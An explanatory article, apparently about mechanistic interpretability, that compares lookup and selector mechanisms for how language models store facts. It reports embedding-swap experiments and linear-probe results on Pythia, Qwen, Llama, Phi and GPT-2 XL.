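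The researchers also ran the reverse of Dugan and colleagues' swap. They kept the trained feedforward layer, replaced all the facts with new ones and calculated new subject embeddings to encode them. Without further training, the model answered many of the new questions correctly, so its feedforward layer had evidently learned a general way to select an answer.

The experimental setups largely determined where the models could store facts, which may explain why the two swaps seem to contradict each other. Dugan and colleagues froze the embeddings and the attention matrices that could have stored facts, so the facts had to go into the feedforward layer. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the embeddings, their models had to use other weights as well. An ordinary language model trains all its weights together and could use any mixture of the two designs.

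### Similar subjects and noisy ones

In the lookup design, the keys are random and don't depend on the answers, so two subjects that share an answer, such as two basketball players, are no closer than any other pair. In the selector design, subjects that share an answer have an identical block in their embeddings, so related subjects are already similar before any feedforward layer acts on them. If subjects have four blocks and different codes are equally far apart, sharing one answer reduces the distance between two subjects by 13 percent. Only subjects that share all four answers have the same embedding.

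The selector's mistakes also suggest that subjects stay distinct. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained models with too few dimensions to store every fact, 78 to 84 percent of the wrong answers were the same subject's answers for a different relation, compared with 0.37 percent expected by chance. The models had found the right subject but failed to isolate the right block. However, each relation's facts were one-to-one, so the experiment doesn't show what training would do if hundreds of athletes shared three sports.

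A lookup layer tolerates noise as long as the right key remains clearly the closest, which is difficult when two similar keys have different answers. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their outputs must be 1.4 apart, the layer has to stretch the difference at least 14-fold, and it will stretch some noise just as much. To store different facts about a celebrity and a stranger with almost the same name, the layer must therefore expand the small difference between their keys instead of contracting it.

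The selector in the example suppresses noise in every block the question isn't about, unless the noise in an entry exceeds 1. Noise in the selected block mostly passes through, so the final choice among the answers has to be robust to it. The selector therefore mainly removes facts that are correct but irrelevant to the question.

Trained language models seem to combine the two designs. In Pythia, the feedforward layers had to add each athlete's sport, as in the lookup design. The resulting activation at the end of the name resembles the selector's embedding in that it makes many answers available at once.

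Ravfogel and colleagues found such answers in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families by training linear probes to predict the answer's output vector from the activation at the subject's last token. In three of the models, they also tested facts from a dataset built on Wikipedia and Wikidata, using only facts that the model knew. The best layer's probes ranked the right answer first in 53 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy was highest about three quarters of the way through the network, which is consistent with earlier layers gradually building up the answer.

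The probes show that the answers are readable, but not which part of the model selects one. Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that attention, rather than a feedforward layer, can select the answer using one head per relation. This is closer to what Geva and colleagues saw in GPT-2 XL, where attention usually extracted the answer.
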